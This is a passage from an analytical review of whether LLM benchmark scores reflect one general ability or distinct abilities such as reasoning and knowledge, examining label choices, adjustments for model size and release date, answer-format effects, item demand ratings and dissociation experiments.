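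The "reasoning" label is harder to defend for HellaSwag. Desai and colleagues cite HELM as one source for the label, but the HELM paper uses HellaSwag to test commonsense knowledge. *OpenCompass* (2026), which describes another evaluation platform, does put HellaSwag under reasoning. But it also puts Humanity's Last Exam there, while describing that test as at the forefront of human knowledge. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) raises the more basic problem that some of HellaSwag's text makes no sense. When none of the endings is good, a model gets credit just for avoiding the worse ones, and it is unclear which ability that shows.

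Burnell and colleagues' factors can't serve as the correct labels, since they come from only 29 early models and a poorly fitting analysis. But the choice of label affects the comparison. Moving HellaSwag from "reasoning" to "knowledge" would change 12 of the 105 pairs in Desai and colleagues' calculation, as seven pairs would stop sharing a label and five would start.

### How wrong labels can hide distinct abilities

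In the earlier example, 12 benchmarks form two groups of six, with correlations of 0.85 within each group and 0.63 between them. If each group measures a distinct ability and the labels are right, the average correlation is 0.22 higher for same-label pairs than for different-label pairs. If the labels are shuffled at random, every pair of benchmarks has the same chance of sharing a label, so the expected average for both kinds of pair is 0.73, the average over all 66 pairs. The difference therefore disappears on average, although the two abilities are as distinct as before.

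This can happen even if the labels aren't random. The next table shows the effect of swapping the labels of a few benchmarks in each group.

| Wrong labels in each group of six | Average correlation, same label | Average correlation, different labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.74 | −0.02 |

Mislabelling one benchmark in six removes more than half of the difference, and mislabelling two in six removes practically all of it. An error rate of one third is high but not absurd for these benchmarks. Of the 13 labelled "reasoning" or "knowledge", Burnell and colleagues classified HellaSwag, OpenbookQA and NaturalQuestions differently. They left out DataImputation because they saw no clear cognitive basis for it, and a similar doubt applies to EntityMatching. GSM8K and MATH, however, clearly belong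 together.

Desai and colleagues check a suspicious label by comparing how strongly a benchmark correlates, on average, with others that share its label and with benchmarks under a different one, ignoring whether the correlations are positive or negative. They tried this on BBQ, a test of social bias. In one BBQ item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that one can't tell. A biased model might say John, but so might a model that reasons poorly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with the reasoning benchmarks than with the other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

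They did not report this check for HellaSwag or any other capability benchmark. It would be less conclusive there because it assumes that most of the other labels are right, which is in doubt for "reasoning" and "knowledge". Another approach is to ignore the labels and look for groups in the correlations. In the example with 12 benchmarks, two groups would appear however the benchmarks were labelled. Ai2's analysis did not use labels and found no separate dimension for knowledge, but it included only six capability benchmarks.

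All three arguments are compatible with distinct abilities, though none shows that such abilities exist. If the labels are wrong, the existing benchmarks may already separate the abilities, and a better grouping would reveal them. If most items mix reading, facts and inference, new labels won't help, and researchers need to write items that each depend more heavily on one of these. If the rankings agree because the tests share formats, researchers need to test each ability in several formats.

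Someone defending Desai and colleagues' result can reply that the labels are the claims being tested. When a benchmark's makers label it a measure of reasoning, people rely on that label to interpret the scores. If the label doesn't help predict which other benchmarks will agree with that benchmark, that is a finding about the label, and it would be odd to correct the labels before testing them. Desai and colleagues take this position themselves, since they ask whether benchmarks measure the concepts they "purport" to measure.

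This is a good argument that current labels are uninformative, but it doesn't support the further claim that reasoning and knowledge are one ability. It also applies only where a benchmark's makers chose its label, and later analysts chose the labels for at least six of the 15. The labels for EntityMatching, DataImputation, TruthfulQA, OpenbookQA and NaturalQuestions come from HELM, and Burnell and colleagues labelled RAFT "comprehension". TruthfulQA's makers, for example, said they were measuring whether a model is truthful, so its failure to group with other knowledge benchmarks would not be evidence against their claims.

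## Whether the agreement survives among models of similar size and date

Much of the agreement between benchmarks remains after researchers adjust for the models' size or release date. This counts against the idea that scale alone makes unrelated abilities look alike. But each adjustment leaves out part of scale, such as the amount of training data. There also seems to be no study that tests, across many closely matched models, whether benchmarks with the same label, such as "reasoning", agree more than benchmarks with different labels.

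### Subtracting the effect of size

Kearns ran the largest analysis of this kind, on 4,395 open models ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. The scores came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on the Hugging Face website. Kearns took 19 subtasks from one of its benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard, and treated each as a separate test. The subtasks include naming the shape that a piece of drawing code produces, detecting sarcasm and evaluating a logical formula. All are multiple-choice, so differences in format can't explain why some pairs of subtasks agree more than others, although the shared format may raise all the correlations.

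The average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64. The highest was 0.93, between two subtasks that both involve looking up the properties of listed objects. The lowest was 0.11, between a subtask about sports and one about working out who is lying.

Kearns then fitted a curve to each subtask, predicting a model's score from its number of parameters, n:

expected score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−α(log n − β))).

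This is the item response formula with the logarithm of size in place of ability and a floor c for guessing. On a subtask with two options, c is 0.5, so a model whose log size equals the difficulty β has an expected score of 0.75. Size predicted scores on some subtasks much better than on others, accounting for 52% of the variance on a subtask about humorous changes to names but only 12% on the one about lying.

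Subtracting the predicted scores from the actual ones leaves the part that size does not explain. The average correlation between these residuals was 0.48, and the first principal component accounted for about 49% of their variance, compared with 62% for the raw scores. So models that did better than expected for their size on one subtask tended to do better than expected on others. Parameter count explained only about a quarter of the average correlation.

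The remaining agreement may still partly reflect scale. A common estimate of training computation is 6 × parameters × training tokens. If one model with 7 billion parameters learns from 2 trillion tokens and another from 14 trillion, the second uses seven times as much computation, but Kearns's curve predicts the same score for both. The sample also contains far fewer than 4,395 independent models. Ilić and Gignac filtered close copies out of a similar collection, but Kearns removed only models with incomplete results.

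### What became of the dominant factor

Kearns also makes the stronger claim that the general factor in earlier studies was an illusion produced by model size. The evidence comes from what Kearns calls the structured capabilities model, which works in three steps.

The first step is to invert the curve above, which converts each score to log((score − c)/(1 − score)), apart from a shift and a change of units. With two options, c is 0.5, so 0.75 becomes log(0.25/0.25) = 0, 0.80 becomes 0.41, 0.90 becomes 1.39 and 0.95 becomes 2.20. A gain from 0.90 to 0.95 therefore counts for about twice as much as one from 0.75 to 0.80, which makes sense if gains near the maximum are harder to achieve.

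Kearns then runs a factor analysis on the transformed scores and interprets its five factors as capabilities. Each subtask has its own error term, so a quirk of one subtask doesn't have to count as a capability. Each capability depends partly on the logarithm of the model's size.

Kearns also fitted simpler versions of the model to see what each change contributed. The table compares two of them with the full model (last row). The shares are of the variance that the five factors explain together, and a lower RMSEA means a better fit.

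| Scores | Size included | Largest factor | Second-largest factor | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72% | 16% | 0.088 |
| Transformed | No | 41% | 37% | 0.062 |
| Transformed | Yes | 41% | 36% | 0.068 |

The dominant factor disappears in the full model, but it disappears just as completely in the version that transforms the scores and leaves size out. The transformation removed it, so this comparison does not show that the factor was a stand-in for size. Adding size improved two criteria that weigh fit against the number of parameters in the statistical model, but it made the fit itself slightly worse.

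An even split between factors also doesn't rule out a general ability, because the factors can correlate. In the full model, size accounts for 38%, 55% and 42% of the variance in the three largest factors. That alone would make them correlate at roughly 0.4 to 0.5.

It is also unclear whether these factors are distinct abilities. One appears in fairly small models and involves counting objects, reading tables and recommending films. Another appears in larger models and involves sarcasm and logical deduction. A third is mostly confined to the largest models and involves keeping track of objects as people swap them. Kearns sees a common theme in each group of tasks, but the groups could also be levels of difficulty, as in Ilić and Gignac's data.

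### Predicting one subtask from the others

Kearns designed the structured capabilities model partly as an alternative to the method in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. Ordinary scaling laws predict performance from training computation, but developers differ in how much they get out of the same amount of computation. Ruan and colleagues dealt with this by putting a short list of capabilities, S, between computation and performance. For a model m in family f, trained with computation C,

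S_m = θ_f log C_m + ν_f.

The capabilities are the principal components of ordinary benchmark scores, and θ and ν give each family its own line. Performance on a new task follows an S-shaped curve in a weighted sum of the capabilities, with the same weights for every family. Knowing a model's capabilities is therefore enough to predict its performance, whatever its family or training computation. Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve using only weaker models and accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would perform on agent tasks.

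Within a family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training computation, which accounted for more than 90% of its variance. Comparing models from one family therefore provides little evidence about whether general ability exists apart from scale. Comparing models from different families is more useful because they can have different capabilities even when trained with the same computation.

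Kearns objects that principal component analysis has no separate error term for each benchmark, so the quirks of particular benchmarks end up in the estimated capabilities. Kearns also objects that the first component is largely a proxy for size. This is less damaging, since Ruan and colleagues wanted a substitute for scale that they could calculate even for models whose training computation is secret.

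To compare the methods, Kearns left out one subtask at a time and estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then fitted the relationship between capabilities and performance to the lowest 80% of scores on the omitted subtask and used it to predict the top 20%. The mean squared error, on the transformed scale, was 1.16 for the structured capabilities model, 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for parameter count alone.

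A model's scores on other subtasks predicted the missing score far better than its parameter count did, so the subtasks share something that size does not capture. The comparison between the two more complex methods was inconclusive (p = 0.64). The structured model did better on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but two equally good methods would split at least that unevenly about 36% of the time. About 70% of the difference in total error came from one subtask, which involves working out when a person was free during the day.

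### Subtracting the effect of release date

Krakauer adjusted for release date instead of size. The data covered 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the scores were missing. Only 19 models had scores on all five of the main benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, GPQA Diamond and HumanEval, which tests programming. The first principal component accounted for 90% of the variance in these scores. After Krakauer subtracted a straight-line trend over time from each benchmark, the first component still accounted for 77%, and the correlations between benchmarks averaged 0.71. If all the benchmarks were equally correlated, the original 90% would correspond to an average correlation of about 0.88, so the agreement weakened but remained strong.

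The remaining correlations do not follow the benchmarks' usual labels. GSM8K correlated most strongly with HumanEval (0.90) and least with GPQA Diamond (0.47), while MATH and GPQA Diamond correlated at 0.86. Krakauer concludes that GSM8K and HumanEval test how well models carry out procedures, while MATH and GPQA Diamond test reasoning. Difficulty could again explain this pattern, because GSM8K and HumanEval are the easier pair.

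Krakauer also subtracted the first principal component itself and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative. Krakauer takes this as a sign that models trade off one ability against another, but most of the pattern follows from arithmetic. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, so once it is removed, each model's five leftover scores must add up to about zero, and a model above zero on some benchmarks must be below zero on others. If the leftover scores on k benchmarks vary equally, their average correlation must be about −1/(k − 1). For five benchmarks that is −0.25, close to Krakauer's average of −0.24.

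Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, studied more recent models using a leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis. On 6 July 2026, the leaderboard had scores on all twelve of Zhu's benchmarks for 96 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the average rank correlation was 0.79. High agreement therefore also occurs in samples that aren't dominated by old, small models.

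Release date accounted for about half the variance in the first factor. In an analysis with three factors, that factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6% when Zhu adjusted for date. This drop of 14.9 percentage points was just under the 15-point threshold Zhu had set in advance for a substantial date effect. Zhu could not adjust for size because most developers of these models don't publish it. In a subset of models with estimates of training computation, those estimates added little once Zhu accounted for date.

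Four of the benchmarks in Zhu's data are labelled "economic" because they imitate paid professional work or tasks that require a model to use tools over several steps. They correlated with the academic benchmarks almost as strongly as with one another, and did not form a separate factor after the adjustment for date.

However, one number did not capture everything the benchmarks had in common. Zhu left out each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. Three factors did better than one, reducing the mean squared error by 0.037 times the variance of the benchmark's scores (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). Three factors also did better for the eight academic benchmarks. These results come from linear prediction methods, which worked best overall; with methods based on decision trees, one factor did better. So there is modest evidence that recent models differ along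 several dimensions, but these don't correspond to the division between economic and academic benchmarks.

Some of the agreement may come from counting each configuration of a model separately. If a model does better on everything when it reasons for longer, including both its high-effort and low-effort versions will make the benchmarks agree, much as including both large and small models does. The single factor that Haznitrama and colleagues found is not independent confirmation, because their 156 models came from the same leaderboard.

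### Whether agreement has weakened since 2024

Krakauer analyzed each period separately to check whether the general factor weakened as developers began to specialize. This also limits the effect of release date. The table shows how much of the variance the first principal component explained in each period. The four-benchmark analysis leaves out GPQA Diamond.

| Period | Four benchmarks | Five benchmarks |
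|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% (8 models) | 92% (7 models) |
| April to September 2024 | 80% (7 models) | 77% (7 models) |
| From September 2024 | 64% (4 models) | – |

Four models are too few to support any conclusion from the 64%, even though it looks like the clearest sign of fragmentation. Four points always fit in a three-dimensional space, so four models can differ in at most three independent directions, however many abilities they have. At most three principal components therefore share all the variance, and the first will be large even if the benchmarks are unrelated. If the four models' scores were random numbers, the first component would explain a little over 60% of the variance on average.

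A share of 64% is thus about what one would expect with no general factor. It is also compatible with a strong one, because correlations from four models vary so much by chance. Krakauer acknowledges that the standard test for the number of factors cannot be applied to this group and calls the group's apparent second factor descriptive. By then, the best models were also close to the maximum on several of these benchmarks, which left little room for differences between them.

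The five-benchmark figures are more informative. In both periods the first component's share of the variance was well above what random numbers would give, so the benchmarks agreed even among models released within about a year of one another. Krakauer considers the fall in that share from 92% to 77%, which corresponds to a fall in the average correlation from about 0.90 to 0.71, a real divergence between models. With only seven models in each period, a change of that size could easily arise by chance for any one pair of benchmarks. Averaging over ten pairs reduces the noise somewhat, but the same few models contribute to every pair.

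### Labels among older and newer models

Desai and colleagues split their sample at October 2024 to check whether the finding that labels don't predict agreement depends on the age of the models. Among the 27 older models, the average correlation was 0.01 lower between capability benchmarks with the same label than between those with different labels. Among the 26 newer models, the difference was zero to two decimal places.

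The result therefore doesn't depend on combining models from before and after that date. But the split does little to control for size. The older half includes Qwen 2.5 0.5B and DBRX, which has 132 billion parameters. The newer half includes Falcon3 1B and DeepSeek V3, which has 685 billion. In both halves the largest open model has more than 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, so size could still largely determine the rankings.

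Whether scale could hide the effect of labels completely depends on how evenly it affects the benchmarks. Suppose every benchmark has the same correlation c with scale. The partial correlation between two benchmarks that correlate at r is then

(r − c²) / (1 − c²).

The formula subtracts the same amount from every correlation, and the division then magnifies the differences between them. If c² is 0.68, a difference of 0.03 between same-label and different-label pairs becomes 0.09, but a difference of zero stays zero. Under this assumption, scale can make the effect of labels look small but can't erase it. However, Desai and colleagues estimated the difference of zero from 53 models, and the true difference may be a few hundredths.

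The assumption is doubtful, though, since Kearns found that size predicts some tasks much better than others. If reasoning benchmarks correlated with scale at 0.6 and knowledge benchmarks at 0.8, scale would contribute 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 to the correlation between two reasoning benchmarks, 0.64 for two knowledge benchmarks and 0.48 for one of each. Desai and colleagues had 28 reasoning pairs and 10 knowledge pairs, so scale would contribute an average of 0.43 for pairs with the same label, about 0.05 less than for pairs with different labels. The measured difference could therefore be zero even if labels had a real effect of about 0.05.

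Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the general dimension that may drive performance on many benchmarks, and suggest that future work subtract the first principal component from every benchmark. The earlier example of 12 benchmarks in two groups shows how sensitive this method could be to grouping. Correlations would fall from 0.85 to 0.39 within groups and from 0.63 to −0.49 between groups. In a uniform set where every correlation was 0.73, they would all fall to −0.09. Anyone could try this with the published data. It would test whether labels matter apart from what all the benchmarks share, but it couldn't distinguish general ability from scale because it would remove both.

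### The comparison that is missing

A better test would use models from many developers with similar parameter counts, amounts of training data and release dates. Researchers would run every model on several reasoning benchmarks and several knowledge benchmarks, then compare the correlations between benchmarks of the same type with the correlations between benchmarks of different types.

Finding enough suitable models is difficult. With only 30, an observed correlation of 0.50 has a 95% interval from about 0.17 to 0.73. The Open LLM Leaderboard has thousands of models, but many are variants of a few originals, and it stopped accepting new models in March 2025. Developers usually keep the size and training data of the strongest current models secret.

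The benchmarks would also have to be long, because closely matched models score similarly. Most of the subtasks Kearns used have 250 items. With the earlier figures for closely matched models (a standard deviation of 5 percentage points in true accuracy), two tests of that length would correlate at no more than about 0.72 on average, even if they measured the same ability.

If benchmarks with the same label agreed clearly more than those with different labels among models of similar size and date, differences in scale would probably have been hiding distinct abilities. If the labels still made no difference and the correlations remained high, scale could not explain the agreement, although a shared format or better training data still might.

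## Whether rankings follow the ability tested or the format of the test

Benchmarks that use the same answer format and scoring method could rank models alike even if they test different abilities. Format clearly affects scores, and in some experiments it also changes rankings. It is much less clear that format explains why reasoning and knowledge benchmarks rank models alike, because the main analysis of this question mostly compares refusal benchmarks with all the others.

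### Format against label

Desai and colleagues compared the effects of format and label using their reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, because each of these labels covers more than one format. Some of the benchmarks are multiple-choice. On others, a model writes a short answer that a program checks against the right one (exact match), or a longer answer that another language model judges. For every pair of benchmarks, they predicted the rank correlation from whether the two share a label and whether they share a format:

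ρ = a + β_concept × (1 if same label, otherwise 0) + β_format × (1 if same format, otherwise 0).

Read as an ordinary regression coefficient, a β_format of 0.275 means that pairs of benchmarks with the same format have correlations 0.275 higher on average than pairs with different formats, after controlling for the label. An ordinary significance test would be misleading because one unusual benchmark affects every pair it belongs to. The partial Mantel test avoids this problem by shuffling the benchmarks' positions in the correlation table many times and repeating the regression after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a coefficient at least as large as the real one.

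| How formats are grouped | β_format | β_concept |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice, exact match, judge | 0.275 (p < 0.0001) | 0.138 (p = 0.003) |
| Judge against all others | 0.526 (p < 0.0001) | −0.058 (p = 0.998) |

Half of the eight reasoning benchmarks are multiple-choice and half are exact-match, so 16 pairs share a label but not a format. The second row counts these pairs as sharing a format too, so agreement between them is no longer evidence for the label over the format. Desai and colleagues also grouped the benchmarks by how strongly they correlate, and multiple-choice and exact-match benchmarks did not separate cleanly. The format effect is therefore mainly a difference between judge-scored benchmarks and the rest. It doesn't seem to depend on which model is the judge, since replacing the judge on four benchmarks left the gap between the two coefficients at 0.58.

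But format and label are very hard to separate in this comparison. Their main analysis kept 20 benchmarks with these three labels. A judge scores nine of them, and all nine test refusal. The only other refusal benchmark, SGBench-mcq, is multiple-choice. The 190 pairs of benchmarks divide as follows when format is classed as judge or non-judge.

| | Same label | Different labels |
|---|---|---|
| Same format | 65 | 26 |
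| Different formats | 9 | 90 |

Only 35 of the 190 pairs of benchmarks can be used to separate the effect of format from the effect of the label. Nine have the same label but different formats, and all nine include SGBench-mcq. The other 26 have the same format but different labels. Of these, 16 pair a reasoning benchmark with a comprehension benchmark, and the two may agree for any of the reasons in the earlier sections.

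Suppose that format has no effect. One trait determines scores on all the reasoning and comprehension benchmarks, and another determines scores on all the refusal benchmarks. Two benchmarks correlate at 0.6 if they measure the same trait and at zero otherwise. The regression would still give a β_format of 0.27 and a β_concept of 0.34. If SGBench-mcq alone then behaved like a reasoning benchmark, β_format would rise to 0.60 and β_concept would fall to 0.00, close to the real values of 0.53 and −0.06. A single benchmark can therefore largely determine whether the label appears to matter.

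SGBench-mcq behaves somewhat like a reasoning benchmark, with rank correlations of 0.51 with Synthetic Reasoning and 0.50 with LSAT. This could be a method effect, but choosing between two options is also a different task from declining a harmful request and may take a different ability. The item-level results don't suggest that SGBench-mcq and the reasoning benchmarks measure the same thing, since using separate latent traits gave gains of 0.035 and 0.030 for these two pairs, more than for a typical pair of one safety and one capability benchmark.

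The bias benchmarks are a fairer test because several measure both gender bias and racial bias. If these were distinct constructs that the benchmarks measured well, gender bias tests from two different benchmarks should agree better than the gender and racial bias tests from the same benchmark. Desai and colleagues found that mean ρ was instead 0.72 higher for tests from the same benchmark. The design of a benchmark can therefore matter far more than what it is supposed to measure. However, bias benchmarks define bias in very different ways, and there is no reason to expect an effect of this size for reasoning and knowledge.

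### Answers without written working

The limits on models' answers may have made the reasoning benchmarks more like knowledge benchmarks. Models had only five tokens for multiple-choice answers and were told to give only the final answer on MATH, so GSM8K was the only mathematics or logic benchmark that explicitly allowed written working. Without written working, a model can still get questions right by recognizing a familiar type of problem or doing a short calculation internally, but it can't write down an intermediate result and build on it.

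Suppose a reasoning score is the sum of skill at answering immediately, skill at working through steps, and peculiarities of the test, with variances of 1, 1 and 0.5. A knowledge score has the same parts except for working through steps. If the parts are independent, preventing models from writing out steps changes the correlations like this:

| Pair of benchmarks | With written working | Without it |
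|---|---|---|
| Two reasoning | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Two knowledge | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| One of each | 0.52 | 0.67 |

The labels would predict agreement well if models could show their working, but otherwise not at all. The limit may also have affected models such as o1 less than others, because they reason in hidden text before giving a visible answer.

The sample also included only 30 items from MATH. Llama 2 70B and Llama 2 7B each answered three of them correctly, a score of 10%. In HELM's results, the larger model scored 26% and the smaller one 11%, although HELM tested versions without chat training and gave them worked examples. The small sample may therefore have hidden a real difference between the two models.

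These conditions can't explain why benchmarks in general agree so closely, because the average rank correlation was still 0.79 on the leaderboard Zhu analyzed, where many models could reason at length. But the conditions could help explain why the "reasoning" label made no difference in Desai and colleagues' results. Running the same models again with room for written working would test this directly.

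### The same questions in two formats

A cleaner way to study format is to keep the questions and remove the answer options. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) did this for 17 models on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, using a second language model to check each free response against the correct answer. Some rankings changed considerably. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to do relatively better without options, while Gemma 3 27B and a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek R1 fell in the MMLU-Pro rankings. The researchers think the GPT models may have done better because they are optimized for chat, where there are no options to choose from.

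Options can also give away the answer. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question.

| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy from the options alone |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |
| TruthfulQA, revised version | 50% | 83% |

Desai and colleagues label HellaSwag "reasoning" and TruthfulQA "knowledge", but a model that was good at spotting suspicious options could do well on both. This would be a method effect that makes the two benchmarks agree despite their different labels. However, the figures show only that the options contain such clues, and models that haven't had this special training may use them much less. The same small model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone before the training and 41% after it.

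Other experiments differ on how much format affects rankings. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots on questions about the day's news, with and without answer options. Accuracy fell from 87% with options to about 70% without them, but the ranking stayed the same. For questions about images, *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) reports a Kendall's τ between the two rankings of 0.67 on one dataset, 0.52 on another and 0.09 on a third. The two formats therefore put about 17%, 24% and 45% of pairs of models in opposite orders.

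Even when the ranking stays the same, results on individual questions can differ greatly between formats. *LongAudioSpan* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long recordings, compared models' answers to the same questions with and without answer options. In 19% of cases a model was right only when it had options, and in 6% only when it didn't. Both answers were clearly right in 21% of cases and clearly wrong in 15%, and the rest earned partial credit in the open format. On one question, all five models gave the right answer in their own words, but four chose a more dramatic wrong answer when given options. On GPQA Diamond, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found 10 questions out of 79 that none of 18 models could answer without options. With options, there were practically no questions that every model got wrong.

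Some of these differences may come from the questions rather than the format, because removing the options can make a question ambiguous. "Which of the following is a noble gas?" has one right answer among four options but several without them. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that people judged specific enough to have a single answer. This removed more than half of the questions and raised the share about science and mathematics. Chance also changes rankings, especially on a set as small as their 126 GPQA questions.

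Each of these experiments compares formats on one set of questions. They show that multiple-choice scores partly reflect something other than the ability to produce an answer. They don't show that this raises the correlation between reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. Testing that would require comparing both kinds of benchmark in both formats.

### Rating what each item demands

Format aside, benchmarks may rank models alike because their items require similar abilities. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) developed ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a method that describes the content of items without using any model's scores. They rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, five cover areas of knowledge, and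 two cover how unusual an item is and how much work it involves. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, with a written description and examples for each level. A separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess, which captures much of the difference between multiple-choice and open questions.

Suppose Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Working out where Sally will look for it might be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning, according to the 2025 preprint by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues. A puzzle about what follows from four statements like "all A are B" or "no C are D" might be level 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for understanding other minds.

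GPT-4o rated the items. To check its ratings, five people rated a sample of the items and then conferred to reach a consensus. GPT-4o's agreement with this consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect, similar to the agreement among the five people before they conferred (0.83).

Zhou and colleagues used the ratings to check whether benchmarks measure what their makers say they do. They counted a benchmark as sensitive to an ability if its items had an average demand of at least 2 on that ability's scale and a standard deviation of at least 1. They counted it as specific if the average demand was below 2 on every scale it wasn't meant to measure. No benchmark did well on both. The group, which calls itself the ADeLe Team, lists 14 benchmarks with the share of their claimed abilities to which they are sensitive. This is 40% for SciBench, a set of university science problems, 17% for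 MMLU-Pro, and zero for nine of the others. LSAT, one of those nine, is meant to test reasoning and reading, but it met the sensitivity criterion only for everyday knowledge and social science.

Some benchmarks may separate models by ability despite the share of zero, because the sensitivity criterion requires demands to vary from item to item. If every LSAT item needed logical reasoning at level 3, the standard deviation would be zero and the test would count as insensitive to logical reasoning, but it could still separate a model that can handle level 4 from one that can handle only level 2. The low specificity matters more here, because it means that many benchmarks make substantial demands on abilities other than the one they are labeled as testing.

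The scores of one reasoning model, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs, illustrate the effect of these extra demands. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easier part of the olympiad benchmark OlymMATH, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on the harder part of OlymMATH. The model did slightly worse on GPQA than on the easier olympiad problems, even though GPQA demands less reasoning. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to GPQA also requiring knowledge of natural and applied science.

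They also estimated each model's ability on every scale as the demand level at which the model succeeds half the time. To keep other demands from interfering, they used only items whose demands on the other scales were no higher than the level being tested. Unlike a factor score or the Epoch Capabilities Index, this estimate doesn't depend on which other models are in the sample.

If the ratings capture something real, they should predict which new items a model will get right. For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a predictor on the ratings of some items and tested it on others. The predictors' AUC, the measure Desai and colleagues used in their item-level analysis, was 0.84 for new items from familiar tasks, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for new benchmarks. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the questions' text did about as well on familiar tasks but worse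 on new tasks (0.79), and its accuracy fell further on new benchmarks.

These predictions could mostly reflect an item's general difficulty, since harder items tend to be demanding in several ways. Zhou and colleagues report that smaller sets of scales predicted much less well, which suggests that several kinds of demand matter. But predicting which items a given model gets right is different from explaining why benchmarks agree on which models get more items right. Two benchmarks can make very different demands and still rank models alike if the models that know more also reason better.

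The benchmarks had quite distinct demand profiles, and most pairs of scales were only weakly or moderately correlated across all items. So the simplest version of the argument that the tests are too alike looks wrong, because the benchmarks don't all need the same mix of abilities. A weaker version is still plausible, because many benchmarks test other abilities along with the one they are labelled as testing.

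### Reasoning items that need little knowledge

*KOR-Bench* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to test reasoning with as little help from prior knowledge as possible ("KOR" stands for "knowledge-orthogonal reasoning"). It has 125 sets of rules, covering invented mathematical operations, logic, ciphers, puzzles and fictional worlds, with ten questions for each. In one cipher, F becomes 3^3 and G becomes 4^1, and the model has to decode 3^34^1. In a question about the series *Attack on Titan*, the best way to preserve food is a very cold mineral called Iceburst Stone, so a model that answers "refrigeration" from ordinary knowledge is wrong.

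To check that the questions depended on the rules, Ma and colleagues also asked them without the rules. GPT-4o could rarely answer correctly from prior knowledge alone. Its accuracy fell from 58% to 13%. On the fictional worlds it fell from 92% to 9%, and the model gave the real-world answer 82% of the time.

Even so, KOR-Bench ranked models much as ordinary benchmarks do. Across 21 models, its scores correlated at 0.87 with MMLU (labelled "knowledge") and at 0.86 with GSM8K (labelled "reasoning"). Ma and colleagues point out that the correlation was highest with MMLU-Pro, which involves more reasoning than MMLU, and take this as support for their design. But if the design had isolated reasoning in a way that affects rankings, KOR-Bench should also have correlated more strongly with GSM8K than with MMLU. With only 21 models, a correlation of 0.87 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.70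 to 0.95, so a modest difference could have gone undetected.

Differences in scale are a more likely explanation for this result than shared knowledge or a shared multiple-choice format, because the 21 models varied widely in size. The items need little knowledge, and many KOR-Bench answers are numbers, expressions or decoded text. Reading comprehension may also play a part, because the rules that Ma and colleagues supply in place of most outside knowledge are long, averaging about 2,400 characters for the ciphers and about 4,600 for the fictional worlds.

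## Whether one ability can be changed without the others

Developers tend to improve many abilities at once, so correlations across models can't show whether those abilities are separate. A more direct approach is to change one ability in a single model and see what happens to the others. Researchers have tried this by training models on one subject and by disabling small parts of them. Some abilities can be changed separately, but the divisions between them don't always match the benchmark labels, and the strongest experiment doesn't cover factual recall.

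### Double dissociation

The test comes from the study of brain injury. A patient known as D.F. could not turn a card to match the angle of a slot, but could push the card through the slot. This is a single dissociation, because the injury harmed one ability (judging an angle) and spared another (using the angle to guide a movement). People with optic ataxia, which follows damage to a different part of the brain, can have the reverse problem, where they can describe the angle but misdirect the hand. The two cases form a double dissociation, a term that the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced in 1955.

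A single dissociation is weaker evidence because it can arise when two tests measure the same ability and one is harder. Suppose damage lowers a model's θ in the item response formula from 3 to 1. On an easy test with b = −1, the expected score falls from 98% to 88%. On a hard test with b = 2, it falls from 73% to 27%. The damage would seem to have greatly reduced one ability and had little effect on another, even though both tests measure the same ability.

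Difficulty can't explain a double dissociation. Suppose one change to a model leaves it scoring 40% in mathematics and 70% in factual recall, while a different change to the same model leaves it scoring 70% in mathematics and 40% in recall. If both scores depended only on one ability, the mathematics scores would imply that the first version has less of it, and the recall scores would imply that it has more. The same contradiction arises if a single change raises one score and lowers the other.

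By this reasoning, if two benchmarks reliably rank two models in opposite orders, that is evidence against a single ability that determines every score. Such reversals are common, but differences in how developers' models handle answer formats, and in how closely their training resembled each benchmark, could also cause them. In an experiment that changes one model, the versions being compared start out the same in both respects. Researchers still need several tests of each ability, since a change might affect only how the model handles one test's format.

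### Training on mathematics alone

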